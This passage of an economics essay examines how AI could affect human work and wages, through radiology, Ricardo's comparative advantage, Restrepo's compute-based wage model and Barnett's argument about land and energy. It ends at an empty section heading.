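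Weak links could explain why demand for radiologists held up. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and help decide on treatment, and *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) argues that the full range of this work can't yet be automated. Garicano emphasises that radiology AI still needs a person, because real hospitals vary more than test data and someone has to be liable for mistakes.

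The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is less satisfied with this explanation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes him as saying that he knows of no specific task at which radiologists still beat AI, so the view of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. Taking responsibility and coping with the unexpected are hard to define as tasks, and outsiders easily overlook them.

Law and insurance may matter just as much. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that American rules prevent patients from replacing a radiologist with AI and providers from billing for AI alone, and that malpractice insurance doesn't cover it. If so, a human does the task partly because the law requires it, and a change in the law could remove that requirement. Copywriters and translators have much less of this protection, so radiology is weak evidence about their future.

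The effect of price on demand also varies within radiology. Breast screening programmes usually invite everyone in an age group, so cheaper readings don't greatly increase the number of scans. In the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening, the price elasticity was in effect close to zero, and radiologists needed fewer hours. A hospital with unfilled vacancies can use the saved hours for other patients. If the shortage of radiologists ended, saving the same hours could reduce hiring.

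A full test would need the number of scans, their price and the hours radiologists spend on them, before and after each hospital adopted AI. Researchers could then calculate how much AI raised output per hour and whether cheaper or faster scans brought in enough patients to keep radiologists busy.

### What can be measured now

Current AI use is the easiest condition to measure, but estimates differ widely. Korinek and colleagues start from mid-2026 data in which 14% of American work consists of tasks that people visibly use Claude for. Based on the share of firms using AI, they assume AI is involved in 10% of that work, or 1.4% of the total. Workers' reports in the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming imply about 8%. Firm surveys can miss employees who use AI on their own initiative, while workers may overstate how much they use it.

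Trials already provide estimates of the savings on individual tasks. Usage records give a rough idea of how often people hand over a task completely. In Korinek and colleagues' mildest scenario, they do so in half of all AI use, which is close to the current share. The scenario values for 2030 are assumptions, not forecasts.

Price elasticities are harder to estimate because they require quality-adjusted prices, which statisticians often lack for services. Translation would be a good place to start, since agencies charge by the word and AI has already cut the cost. Economists can estimate substitution between tasks only from earlier technologies, and past rates of new task creation date from periods when machines could not do the new tasks. Job advertisements could show new tasks as they appear, but researchers would have to check whether employers give those tasks to people or to AI.

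Economists can measure investment in capital well, but they lack a good measure of the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks past technologies had automated, an approach they call "heroic". Nobody can measure how complex the hardest human tasks are until a machine has done them. Rising wages wouldn't rule out a coming fall in demand for workers, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages are close to their peak just before they collapse.

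## What does comparative advantage say about AI and human work?

If AI keeps improving, many people may end up doing work that a machine could do better. Some economists expect such work to survive, and perhaps to pay well, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when its opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative it gives up, is lower than another producer's. A machine can produce more per hour than a person in every task, which is called an absolute advantage, and still have a higher opportunity cost in some of them.

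### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The English economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817 in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. His chapter *On Foreign Trade* compares how many men England and Portugal would each need to make a given quantity of cloth in a year, and how many to make a given quantity of wine. For each country, dividing the number of men needed for the wine by the number needed for the cloth gives the amount of cloth the winemakers could have made instead.

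| | Men for the cloth | Men for the wine | Cloth given up for the wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 0.89 |

Portugal needs fewer men than England to make either good. It also gives up less cloth to make the wine, so it has a comparative advantage in wine and England has one in cloth. If they trade the cloth for the wine, England gets wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90.

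In a footnote, Ricardo applies the same reasoning to two men. One is 20% better than the other at making hats and 33% better at making shoes. Ricardo concludes that both gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

### An example with designs and consultations

Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or give 50 consultations in an hour, and a person can make 1 design or give 2 consultations. In the time each takes to give one consultation, the AI could make 2 designs (100 ÷ 50) and the person could make half a design (1 ÷ 2). The AI is faster at both tasks, but the person has a comparative advantage in consultations.

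The table shows what they produce in an hour, first separately and then with the person giving only consultations.

| | Designs | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| AI, separately | 80 | 10 |
| Person, separately | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **80.5** | **11** |
| AI, after specialising | 82 | 9 |
| Person, after specialising | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **82** | **11** |

Specialising yields 1.5 more designs and the same number of consultations. If the person sells one of her consultations to the AI's owner for 1 design, she ends up half a design better off than before, and the owner 1 design better off.

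She won't sell a consultation for less than the half design it costs her, and the owner won't pay more than the 2 designs it would cost to use the AI. With $p$ for the price of a consultation in designs, her hourly pay is $2p$:

$$0.5 \le p \le 2 \quad\text{so}\quad 1 \le 2p \le 4$$

The person earns between 1 and 4 designs an hour. The AI earns 100, so she earns at most 4% as much, or what the AI produces in 2.4 minutes.

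Where her pay falls in that range depends on how many people are looking for work. If customers want more consultations than people can give, the AI has to give some too, and its owner will offer them only at a price of 2 designs each. People can then charge the same price and earn the full 4 designs an hour. If there are so many people that some of them have to make designs, competition pushes everyone's pay down to 1 design an hour.

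The gain comes entirely from the difference in opportunity costs. If the AI could give 200 consultations an hour instead of 50, it would give up half a design for each one, as the person does, and specialising would bring no gain. At 400 an hour, the comparative advantage would reverse and the person would do better to make designs. Progress in AI can therefore change which job suits a person best even if her abilities stay the same.

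### Smith's case for well-paid human work

The economics blogger Noah Smith applied the principle to AI in a 2024 post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, and reposted it with clarifications in 2026. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and he thinks the most likely one is computing capacity, or compute. Every use of AI requires compute, which is in limited supply at any given time, while human work requires none.

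In Smith's example, a fixed amount of compute can do an hour's work as a doctor, worth $1,000, or as an electrical engineer, worth $2,000. A human doctor's hour is worth $200. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it that way means giving up $2,000 of engineering. With the AI as engineer and the person as doctor, they produce $2,200. If they swapped roles, they would produce $1,000 plus the value of the person's engineering, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

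As people find more uses for AI, customers compete for the compute, and it goes to the most valuable uses. People do the work that remains. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI could pay them generously. If GDP per person reached $10 million in 2024 dollars, he thinks rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. A doctor with 2,000 appointments a year would then take in $4 million, which is very high by today's standards but would be only 40% of GDP per person.

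Many readers took Smith to be promising good jobs however capable AI becomes. In the repost, he stresses that he had called this outcome possible, not guaranteed. The outcome also depends on the limits on AI lasting. Smith favours some legal restriction on data centres because AI could otherwise take too much of the energy and land that people need. He also argues that even very abundant compute would still have a high opportunity cost.

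Smith still overstates the principle when he writes that, with such limits, comparative advantage will ensure that people have good jobs. Suppose the human doctor's hour were worth $5 instead of $200. The AI would still be more valuable as an engineer and the person would still see the patients, but for at most $5 an hour. The high pay in Smith's example comes from the value he assigns to human work, and comparative advantage does not determine that value.

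The term "comparative advantage" is also often used for a different argument, that people can contribute something AI can't yet do well. *Why I'm worried about job loss* quotes the writer David Oks, who says the question is whether adding a person to a process can increase or improve its output. An essay on Econlib from May 2026 similarly points to the parts of a radiologist's job that go beyond reading scans. In these cases, people's position weakens as AI improves. In Smith's example, the AI could already do the person's work better than she does, and she is useful only because she frees compute for engineering.

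### What the principle does not prove

Ricardo's reasoning proves that two producers with different opportunity costs can produce more by specialising, and that some price leaves both better off than if they didn't trade. But the weaker producer may still not earn enough to live on. If a day's food and rent cost 40 designs, the person in the example would have to work at least ten hours a day at the highest possible pay, and at the lowest she could not earn enough to survive.

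Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how many people will have jobs. Ricardo's example assumes that every worker in both countries has work. If the minimum wage were 5 designs an hour, nobody would hire the person, because her work is worth at most 4, even though she and the AI's owner could both gain from a deal at 3. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while most of the gains go to the owners of capital.

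Supporters of the principle concede much of this. The Econlib essay accepts that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people can become more productive by specialising and trading with AI, and calls the case for higher wages plausible but "not a mathematical deduction".

Trade with AI can also leave a person worse off than before the AI existed. Suppose each of her clients would have given up 6 designs to do a consultation themselves. She sold two consultations an hour at 5 designs each, so she earned 10 designs an hour. Now the AI's owner will sell them a consultation for just over 2 designs, so she can earn no more than about 4 an hour. That is still better than the 1 design an hour she could make herself, but her pay has fallen by about 60%. She can't avoid the loss by refusing to deal with AI, because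 her clients can still buy from its owner.

Her clients gain more than she loses, so people as a group would come out ahead if nothing else changed. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell makes this point about wages in general. Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. In the simplest models, people likewise earn more by trading with capable machines, even as workers' share of total income falls towards zero. He also thinks wages themselves could fall to zero.

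The group's gain is certain only if people keep the same tools and other capital to work with. Ricardo stated a similar condition. He wrote that if capital and workers could move freely, England's capitalists would profit from having both the cloth and the wine made in Portugal. He believed that most owners would keep their money at home because they distrusted foreign governments and disliked leaving their country. A company choosing between equipment for its staff and more computing capacity has no similar reason to favor its staff. If it chooses the computing, its staff have less to work with, and trade may not make up for the loss.

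Ricardo argued that countries gain from trade, but in a later chapter of the same book he withdrew his earlier view that labour-saving machinery benefits everyone, and wrote that it is "often very injurious" to workers. He imagines a capitalist with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. One year the capitalist has half his workers build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After spending his usual £2,000 on himself, he is as rich as before but has only £5,500 left for the next year's wages.

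The example assumes that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods produced the year before, which poorly describes a modern economy. Ricardo also expected new savings to restore the demand for workers in time, and he did not want governments to discourage machinery. But the example still shows how an investment can profit its owner while reducing the amount spent on labour.

### The cost of dealing with people

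The simple example leaves out the time needed to explain the person's work, check it and correct mistakes. An hour of her consultations saves the AI 2.4 minutes. If the AI spends 2.4 minutes briefing and checking her, hiring her saves it no time, and there is no gain from which to pay her.

The actual limit on overhead is lower, because she could make 1 design an hour on her own, and that design would take the AI 36 seconds. Both sides gain only if the overhead is below 1.8 minutes. If it is 2 minutes, the deal saves 24 seconds of AI time, enough to make two-thirds of a design, so she would do better working alone.

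The limit also shrinks as AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times as fast at both tasks, opportunity costs don't change and the person keeps her comparative advantage. But an hour of her work then saves only 14 seconds of AI time. The deal remains worthwhile only if briefing and checking become much faster too.

Lower quality can have the same effect. Suppose the AI makes no mistakes, one in ten of the person's consultations is wrong, and correcting each mistake reduces output by 20 designs. Her two consultations an hour then reduce output by an average of 4 designs, which cancels their entire value.

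The economist Brian Albrecht argues the opposite, based on the cost of errors. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) expects human-supervised production to win in surgery, aviation and structural engineering however cheap AI becomes, because one failure can cost far more than automation saves. This is convincing as long as supervision prevents failures. If AI became more reliable alone than with a person involved, the same costs would be a reason to keep people out. Albrecht accepts that a person who adds only a little to what the AI would produce alone isn't worth a wage.

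One version of the objection is that AI won't trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could be useful. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of food a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour. She argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell ants what to do or promise them payment, whereas AI can talk to people.

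Grace's reply removes one obstacle to trade but doesn't show that the others are small enough for trade to be worthwhile. She also acknowledges that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people do. People would then have only their time to offer, and whether trade was worthwhile would depend on how little AI time it took to use theirs.

A better reply is that much human work needs no AI time at all. When a patient books a human doctor, the two talk directly, so the AI's owner doesn't have to brief or check anyone, and the compute remains available for engineering. The patient weighs the lower price against the risk of a worse diagnosis. The 1.8-minute limit therefore matters most inside organisations where AI does most of the work and people would have to fit into its process, and much less to someone who sells to other people.

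### When buyers prefer a person

The example so far assumes that clients value a consultation equally whether a person or an AI gives it. If they instead value one human consultation as much as five AI consultations, and each AI consultation trades for 2 designs, they will give up to 10 designs for a human one. The person can then earn up to 20 designs an hour instead of 4. If clients refuse AI consultations altogether, the AI's speed no longer limits what a person can charge. People then have an absolute advantage, because they sell something that AI can't supply.

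In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas argues that this preference will support many jobs. His example is Starbucks, which automated much of its work and cut café staff, then decided this was a mistake. It is now hiring more baristas per store. The company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement for customers came from the added baristas.

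Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind added 44% to the value of a print made by a person and 21% to the value of one made by AI. They conclude that AI's involvement makes a work seem easy to copy, however few copies exist. This is evidence that people value human work differently when they want something exclusive. It may not apply to work that people don't need to be exclusive, such as a tax return.

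The result for video games was different. In the experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers were willing to pay 6.8 cents more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones when they didn't know which was which. When the researchers told them that no human had helped make the AI games, the premium was 6.0 cents, which was not statistically different. Telling consumers that the human designer would receive what they paid didn't matter either. But a game from a stranger involves no personal contact, so this is weak evidence about nurses or teachers.

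Some buyers even prefer a machine. *Human or Robot?* (2025) cites research in which people buying medicine for a sexually transmitted disease preferred a robot because they felt less judged. But customers of luxury services were less keen on robots than customers of ordinary services.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. According to the Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply than a person. Their abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes concerns about performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which don't. Objections to automating the other 42% could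 protect many jobs, especially if they lead to laws. But respondents didn't have to pay for their preferences, and some might choose the machine if a human cost ten times as much.

Imas expects demand for human service to grow because people shift their spending toward it as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. He counts education, care, hospitality and similar work as a "relational sector" that already employs nearly 50 million Americans. Many of those jobs exist because no machine can yet do them, so the number doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person once a machine could do the work.

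Trammell doubts that the preference for human work will keep labour's share of income high. Rich people have long spent more than poor people on human performers. Yet societies are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and spending on performers is still close to zero as a share of income. Wages in the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. He thinks new products attracted the extra money, just as new soft drinks cut original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. AI could invent new products faster than ever.

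Time is a further obstacle, because going to a concert takes an evening as well as the money for a ticket. If AI entertainment became much better in every respect except that no human performed it, many people might not go to the concert even if it were free. These arguments are strong for performers, who compete with everything else people could do for fun, but weaker for nursing and childcare, where the customer needs someone's attention anyway and may care a great deal about who provides it.

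Imas and Trammell disagree less than it first appears, because Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Albrecht calculates how low it could go if AI took over almost everything. If 85% of spending involved no human work, and at least 30% of the rest went to workers, their share of income would be at least

$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 4.5\%$$

Employee pay and benefits now make up about half of US gross domestic income. If that share fell to 4.5% and the number of workers stayed the same, the economy would have to grow about elevenfold for average pay to match today's.

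## What would set wages if machines could do every task?

*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage can show which tasks people should do once machines can do everything, but not what those tasks will pay. In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Restrepo (2025) concludes that wages would depend on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. Wages would stay above zero and could be higher than before AGI, but workers would receive an ever smaller share of income.

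### Measuring human work in compute

In Restrepo's model, either people or compute can do any task. If $L$ is the hours people spend on a task, $q$ is the compute assigned to it and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to match one hour of human work, the amount of work done is

$$X = L + \frac{q}{\alpha}$$

AGI means $\alpha$ is finite for every task, though it may be so high that using AI isn't worthwhile. Compute here includes the energy and machines that AI needs for physical work. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of human touch, so a preference for human therapists, for example, only raises $\alpha$. Total compute is finite at any time but grows without limit.

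Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if holding the amount of it fixed would eventually either stop economic growth or make its price rise without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing research are likely examples. Other tasks are supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of this work without its price rising without limit. He suggests crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples. Firms eventually automate every bottleneck, because its price would otherwise rise until using compute for it became profitable. They may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

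Suppose every task is a bottleneck, so that AI does at least part of the work in all of them. An hour of human work then frees $\alpha$ units of compute for use elsewhere, and we can count people as extra compute. Let $Q$ be the total amount of compute and $H$ the amount it would take to replace all human work. Restrepo also assumes constant returns to scale, which means that doubling all inputs doubles output. Output is then proportional to the combined total:

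$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

Here $A$ is the value of what one more unit of compute produces, which is also its price in a competitive market. A worker who replaces $c$ units of compute adds $A \times c$ to output, so the wage is

$$w = A \times c$$

For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers and makes one product, which sells for $45 and takes one hour of design and one hour of assembly. AI needs 2 units of compute to match an hour of design and 1 unit to match an hour of assembly. It can make the product with 3 units, so each unit is worth $15. People earn most in design, where an hour of their work replaces 2 units, so their wage is $30 an hour.

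With 1,000 units of compute, output is $15 × (1,000 + 200) = $18,000 an hour. Workers receive $3,000 of that, a labour share of 16.7%. With 10,000 units, output is $153,000 and the wage is still $30, so the labour share falls to about 2%.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Value of a unit of compute | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,250 | – | $22.50 | 100% |
| 50 | $3,375 | $22.50 | $22.50 | 67% |
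| 1,000 | $18,000 | $15 | $30 | 16.7% |
| 10,000 | $153,000 | $15 | $30 | 2% |

Without AI, each product takes two hours of human work, so an hour earns $22.50. The first 100 units of compute go to assembly, where each unit replaces an hour of work. After that, people do only design, and AI does all the assembly and the rest of the design. The wage can't rise above $30 an hour, because firms would then replace an hour of human design work with 2 more units of compute.

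### Why AI doesn't leave design to people

People in this example have a comparative advantage in design because they give up one hour of assembly for each hour of design, while AI gives up the equivalent of two. In Ricardo's example, England made only cloth and Portugal made only wine, so we might expect AI to do only assembly.

But 100 people can design only 100 products an hour. If AI did no design, 900 of the 1,000 units of compute would be idle, and output would be $4,500 instead of $18,000. Restrepo explains that comparative advantage requires only one of the two sides to specialise. When one side is very large, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price.

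People then get the best rate that trade with AI allows, as with the consultations in the earlier example. Here that rate is two hours of assembly for an hour of design.

Supplementary work pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace it, because firms would automate it if its wage rose that high. If replacing a hotel receptionist would take 2 units of compute, costing $30 in total, the job pays less than $30 however rich the guests become. Restrepo thinks firms leave such work to people because so many are available that hiring them costs less than using compute.

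This limit on pay disappears if no amount of compute can replace a person. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published response to the chapter, gives the example of athletes, since human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that pay for work AI can't do must rise with the economy's output, while pay for automated work falls towards the cost of compute. It calls the higher pay precarious because it would end if a breakthrough let AI do the work.

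### How far would compute have to grow?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, and that the economy's computers could perform about 10<sup>21</sup>. If replacing a person took as much computation as a brain performs, those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Compute would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8-million-fold, or double 16 to 23 times, to match 8 billion people and so reduce the labour share to half.

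The estimate of computing capacity is from 2023, and AI may need far more or far less computation than a brain to do the same job, so the calculation is of little use for predicting timing. But it shows that human work could keep a large share of income for some time after AGI becomes possible, if running AGI takes a lot of compute.

Compute may also stop growing before the labour share gets close to zero. Thompson and colleagues show that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Progress has lasted longer for the graphics chips that run AI, but they face the same physical limits. If AI stayed more expensive than people for many tasks, firms might have no reason to keep adding compute.

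### Could wages end up lower than before AGI?

In the example, AGI raises the wage from $22.50 to $30. Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI, because people could always set up an economy without it.

Suppose a small, representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and works as people did before. In the example, each of them produces $22.50 an hour. The main economy loses the output they were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. Competitive markets arrange production so that no such move can raise total output, so the main economy must lose at least as much as the zone gains. Average wages in the main economy must therefore be at least $22.50, even if nobody actually moves.

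The guarantee covers workers as a group, so some can still lose. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, prove in a similar way that AI raises total labour income. But when AI knows only as much as routine workers do, the least knowledgeable people in their model earn less, because they compete with AI for routine work and the best human experts switch from helping them to helping AI.

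Thompson and colleagues add that the argument compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, and they could lose that benefit. In the simulation by Korinek and Suh described earlier, wages rise to 6.6 times their original level and then fall back to that level. This outcome satisfies Restrepo's guarantee about total wages, even though workers lose most of what they earned at the peak.

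Restrepo also assumes that compute and human work are the only scarce inputs. Suppose instead that each worker also needs a machine that rents for $5 an hour, which leaves $17.50 of the original $22.50. If firms using AI can earn $20 an hour with the same machine, its rent rises to $20. A worker in the zone without AGI is then left with $2.50, so the zone no longer guarantees the old wage.

*Wages under superintelligence*, a blog post, objects to the optimistic view by arguing that AI could price people out of the market for capital and leave them with what they can earn with their bare hands, even while total capital grows quickly. One reader replied that communities such as the Amish already live apart from the modern economy and do much better than that. Such a community can carry on if it owns its land and tools, but one that rents them would have to pay as much as AI firms do.

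Firms would normally build more machines until the rent came down again. Trammell describes a case in which the rent stays high because fully automated production always has profitable uses for more capital. Firms divide their capital between automated production and production that needs people, so that capital earns the same return in both. As automated production improves, they move capital into it from production that needs people. If capital earns a third of the income from production that needs people, his formula implies that wages halve each time automated production becomes four times as productive.

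Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, give more general conditions under which new technology raises the average wage. With constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate, the average wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In most data, investment goods have been getting relatively cheaper, which is reassuring about ordinary technology. But the interest rate would rise in Trammell's case, and Caselli and Manning say their method is not well suited to robots that can fully replace people.

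Restrepo replies that the total of wages and income from all scarce inputs other than compute still can't fall. In the example, the machine's owner gains the $15 that the person renting it loses. This protects workers only if they own enough of those inputs, and land and energy raise the same problem. He also expects AGI to increase the supply of other inputs.

### Does AI's opportunity cost rise without limit?

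Noah Smith's argument that people could still have well-paid work depends on compute having more valuable uses than doing people's jobs. Some readers objected that compute could become too cheap for this to matter. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. He concludes that AI's opportunity cost goes "up and up and up, without limit".

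Restrepo's model supports part of this. In the example, a unit of compute is worth $22.50 when compute is scarce and $15 once there are 1,000 units. As compute grows from 1,000 to 10,000 units, total spending on it rises from $15,000 to $150,000 an hour, but each unit is still worth $15 because supply has grown as fast as demand. Restrepo proves that once AI's abilities stop changing, adding compute never raises the value of a unit, which settles at a constant above zero.

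Smith is therefore right that compute can still have an opportunity cost when it is abundant, but in this model abundance alone doesn't raise that cost. He predicts that people in a very rich society would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment, but if an equally good AI appointment used $30 of compute, a human doctor could charge no more than $30, however rich the patients were.

More efficient AI raises the value of compute, but not necessarily wages. If AI needed half as much compute for both design and assembly, a unit of compute would be worth $30 instead of $15, but a designer would replace only 1 unit and still earn $30. If AI became twice as efficient at assembly alone, a unit would be worth $18 and designers would earn $36. Wages depend on how much compute AI needs for people's best task compared with the rest of the work.

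Smith's claim does hold in an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research. New technology then raises the output of every unit of compute and every hour of human work. Its long-run growth rate is

$$g_{\text{technology}} = \frac{g_{\text{compute}}}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and $\beta$ is 2, technology grows 10% a year and output grows 30%. The value of a unit of compute and the wage both rise 10% a year without limit, while the labour share still falls towards zero.

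This optimistic result depends on new technology continuing to raise the productivity of workers as much as that of machines, so more AI alone is not enough. In Trammell's example, the improvements go to automated production instead, and wages fall.

### What if compute outgrows the supply of useful problems?

In Restrepo's model, compute keeps its value because there is always more for it to do. Garicano considers what happens if there isn't always more to do, using a model that builds on one by Ide and Talamàs. In those two models, production consists of solving problems, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer.

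Suppose a solved problem is worth $100, AI can solve 80% of problems, and each attempt takes one unit of compute. If there are more problems than AI and people can attempt, a unit of compute is worth $80. A person who can solve half the problems alone may still have a well-paid job. She asks AI for help with the other half, and each request takes a fifth of a unit, so she uses an average of a tenth of a unit per problem, which costs $8. With this help she also solves 80% of problems, so she produces an average of $80 per problem and earns $72.

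This is the same wage rule as Restrepo's. She saves nine-tenths of a unit of compute, and 0.9 × $80 = $72.

Now suppose there are 1,000 problems and enough compute to attempt 1,200. Some compute sits idle, and its owners undercut one another until the price falls to zero. Saving compute is then worth nothing, so she loses her job, as does everyone else who can't solve problems beyond the AI's ability. People who can solve such problems still work on them. The $80 now goes to whoever controls access to the problems.

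Restrepo's guarantee does not hold here because problems are a third scarce input. Workers who set up their own economy would have to pay $80 for each problem, which is more than most of them could earn from it.

Firms can prevent this outcome by creating new problems for AI, as long as the packaging cost described earlier is low enough. If packaging costs $30 per problem, a unit of compute is worth $80 − $30 = $50, and the person in the example earns $45. If packaging costs $80 or more, compute becomes worthless.

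The disagreement is therefore mainly about returns to scale. Restrepo assumes constant returns, meaning that doubling compute and human work doubles output, but doubling both may add nothing if the number of problems is fixed. Smith's claim needs a stronger assumption than Restrepo's, that demand for AI grows faster than its supply. Thompson and colleagues doubt that constant returns would last, since minerals could run short and people could have enough of some goods. Trammell considers constant returns a reasonable approximation as long as the economy isn't too different from today's.

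Compute is still valuable. Carollo and colleagues found a rise in memory chip prices, which suggests that profitable uses for compute exceed the available supply. Garicano also sees many unsolved problems in education, medicine, infrastructure and science. But neither observation shows that uses for compute will remain easy to find as its supply grows.

The outcome also depends on whether AI can work without a person. If every problem needs a person to make a judgement or take responsibility, a surplus of compute makes people the scarce input. Everyone then has work, and all income goes to labour. Wages become more equal, because expert knowledge adds less when everyone can consult a very capable AI. A law requiring human involvement could have some of these effects, but it would reduce output. Ide and Talamàs find that AI that can only advise people helps the least knowledgeable most, while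 AI that can work alone produces more output.

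## Could competition for land and energy push wages below the cost of living?

Restrepo accepts that the reasoning behind his guarantee about total wages "breaks down" if people have to compete with AI for other scarce inputs. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) argues that competition for land and energy could eventually push wages below the cost of living.

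### More workers on the same land

Barnett treats AGI as a huge addition to the workforce, because it can do every job that people do, including physical work. He uses a standard production function with land as a third input:

$$Y = A\,L^{a}K^{b}T^{c}, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

Here $L$ is labour from people and AGI together, $K$ is capital, $T$ is land and $A$ is the level of technology. The wage is labour's marginal product:

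$$w = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}T^{c}$$

Barnett gives no values for the exponents, which are also each input's share of income. Suppose they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AGI multiplies labour and capital by 100 and the amount of land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of

$$100^{-0.4} \times 100^{0.3} = 100^{-0.1} \approx 0.63$$

The wage falls by 37%, even though output is 63 times as high. Technology would have to improve by about 58% ($100^{0.1} \approx 1.58$) to keep the wage steady.

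A fall of 37% would still leave most workers in rich countries well above subsistence. With these exponents, labour and capital would have to grow 10-billion-fold to cut the wage by 90%, but if land's exponent were 0.3, growth of about 2,200-fold would be enough. The formula assumes that producers can always use more labour and capital in place of land. If that became harder as land ran short, wages would fall faster.

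An hour's pay also buys 37% less of goods in general. Land becomes 63 times as expensive, so an hour's pay buys only 1% as much of it as before. Food and housing need more land than most goods do, and poor people spend a larger share of their income on them.

Wages could fall further if AGI spread faster than factories, roads and other ordinary capital. If labour grew 100-fold and capital didn't grow, the wage would fall by 84%. Barnett notes that doubling the American railway network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. But he expects AGI to help build physical capital and speed up invention, so he thinks wages may well rise for many years after AGI arrives.

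His pessimism is mainly about the long run, because he thinks technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding more AGI workers to the same land can only push wages down.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduces the number of workers and the shortage pushes pay back up. AGI removes this floor. Suppose a machine can do a person's work for $2 a day in electricity and upkeep. Competition can then push the person's wage down to $2. If people can't live on that and stop working, machines replace them and the wage stays at $2.

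Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are Barnett's judgement rather than a result of the model. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AGI with management. The argument about physical limits gives little support to any particular date, since Barnett believes technology is still far from those limits.

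### Why comparative advantage doesn't prevent this

As Barnett points out, comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low. The person giving consultations in the earlier example had to work at least ten hours a day to pay for food and rent. Suppose the owners of AI systems bid up the price of land until food and rent cost ten times as much. Opportunity costs wouldn't change, so she and the AI's owner would still gain from trading, but she would have to work at least 100 hours a day to support herself.

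### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that didn't prevent their decline. According to Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890 and by about 90% in Europe, where motor vehicles replaced them.

Noah Smith discusses the precedent of horses in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Feed became cheaper, but horses also needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both became more valuable in other uses. Suppose a horse's work was worth $20 a day once trucks competed for the same work, while its stable, feed and care cost $25. The horse could still do useful work, but its owner would lose $5 a day by keeping it.

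People could face the same squeeze if machines held down the value of their work while other uses of land and energy raised their cost of living. But horses owned nothing, so they gained nothing when city land became more valuable, and their owners decided how many to keep and breed. Many people own homes, shares or pension funds, so they have more than their wages to live on.

People can also vote, and voters have already responded to data centres. HEC Paris reports that in July 2026 a US House committee voted 52–0 to advance a bill on making data centres pay their own electricity costs. Two days later, the White House expanded a voluntary pledge under which large operators are expected to fund the power stations and grid equipment their projects need.

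Smith thinks most governments would step in well before people starved, but this protection can fail people without property or political power, whose position is much closer to that of the horses. In one of his examples, growing crops for distant buyers is thought to have worsened a famine in India that killed millions in the late 1800s. Indians were then under British rule and could not vote the government out.

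### Could the supply of land and energy grow too?

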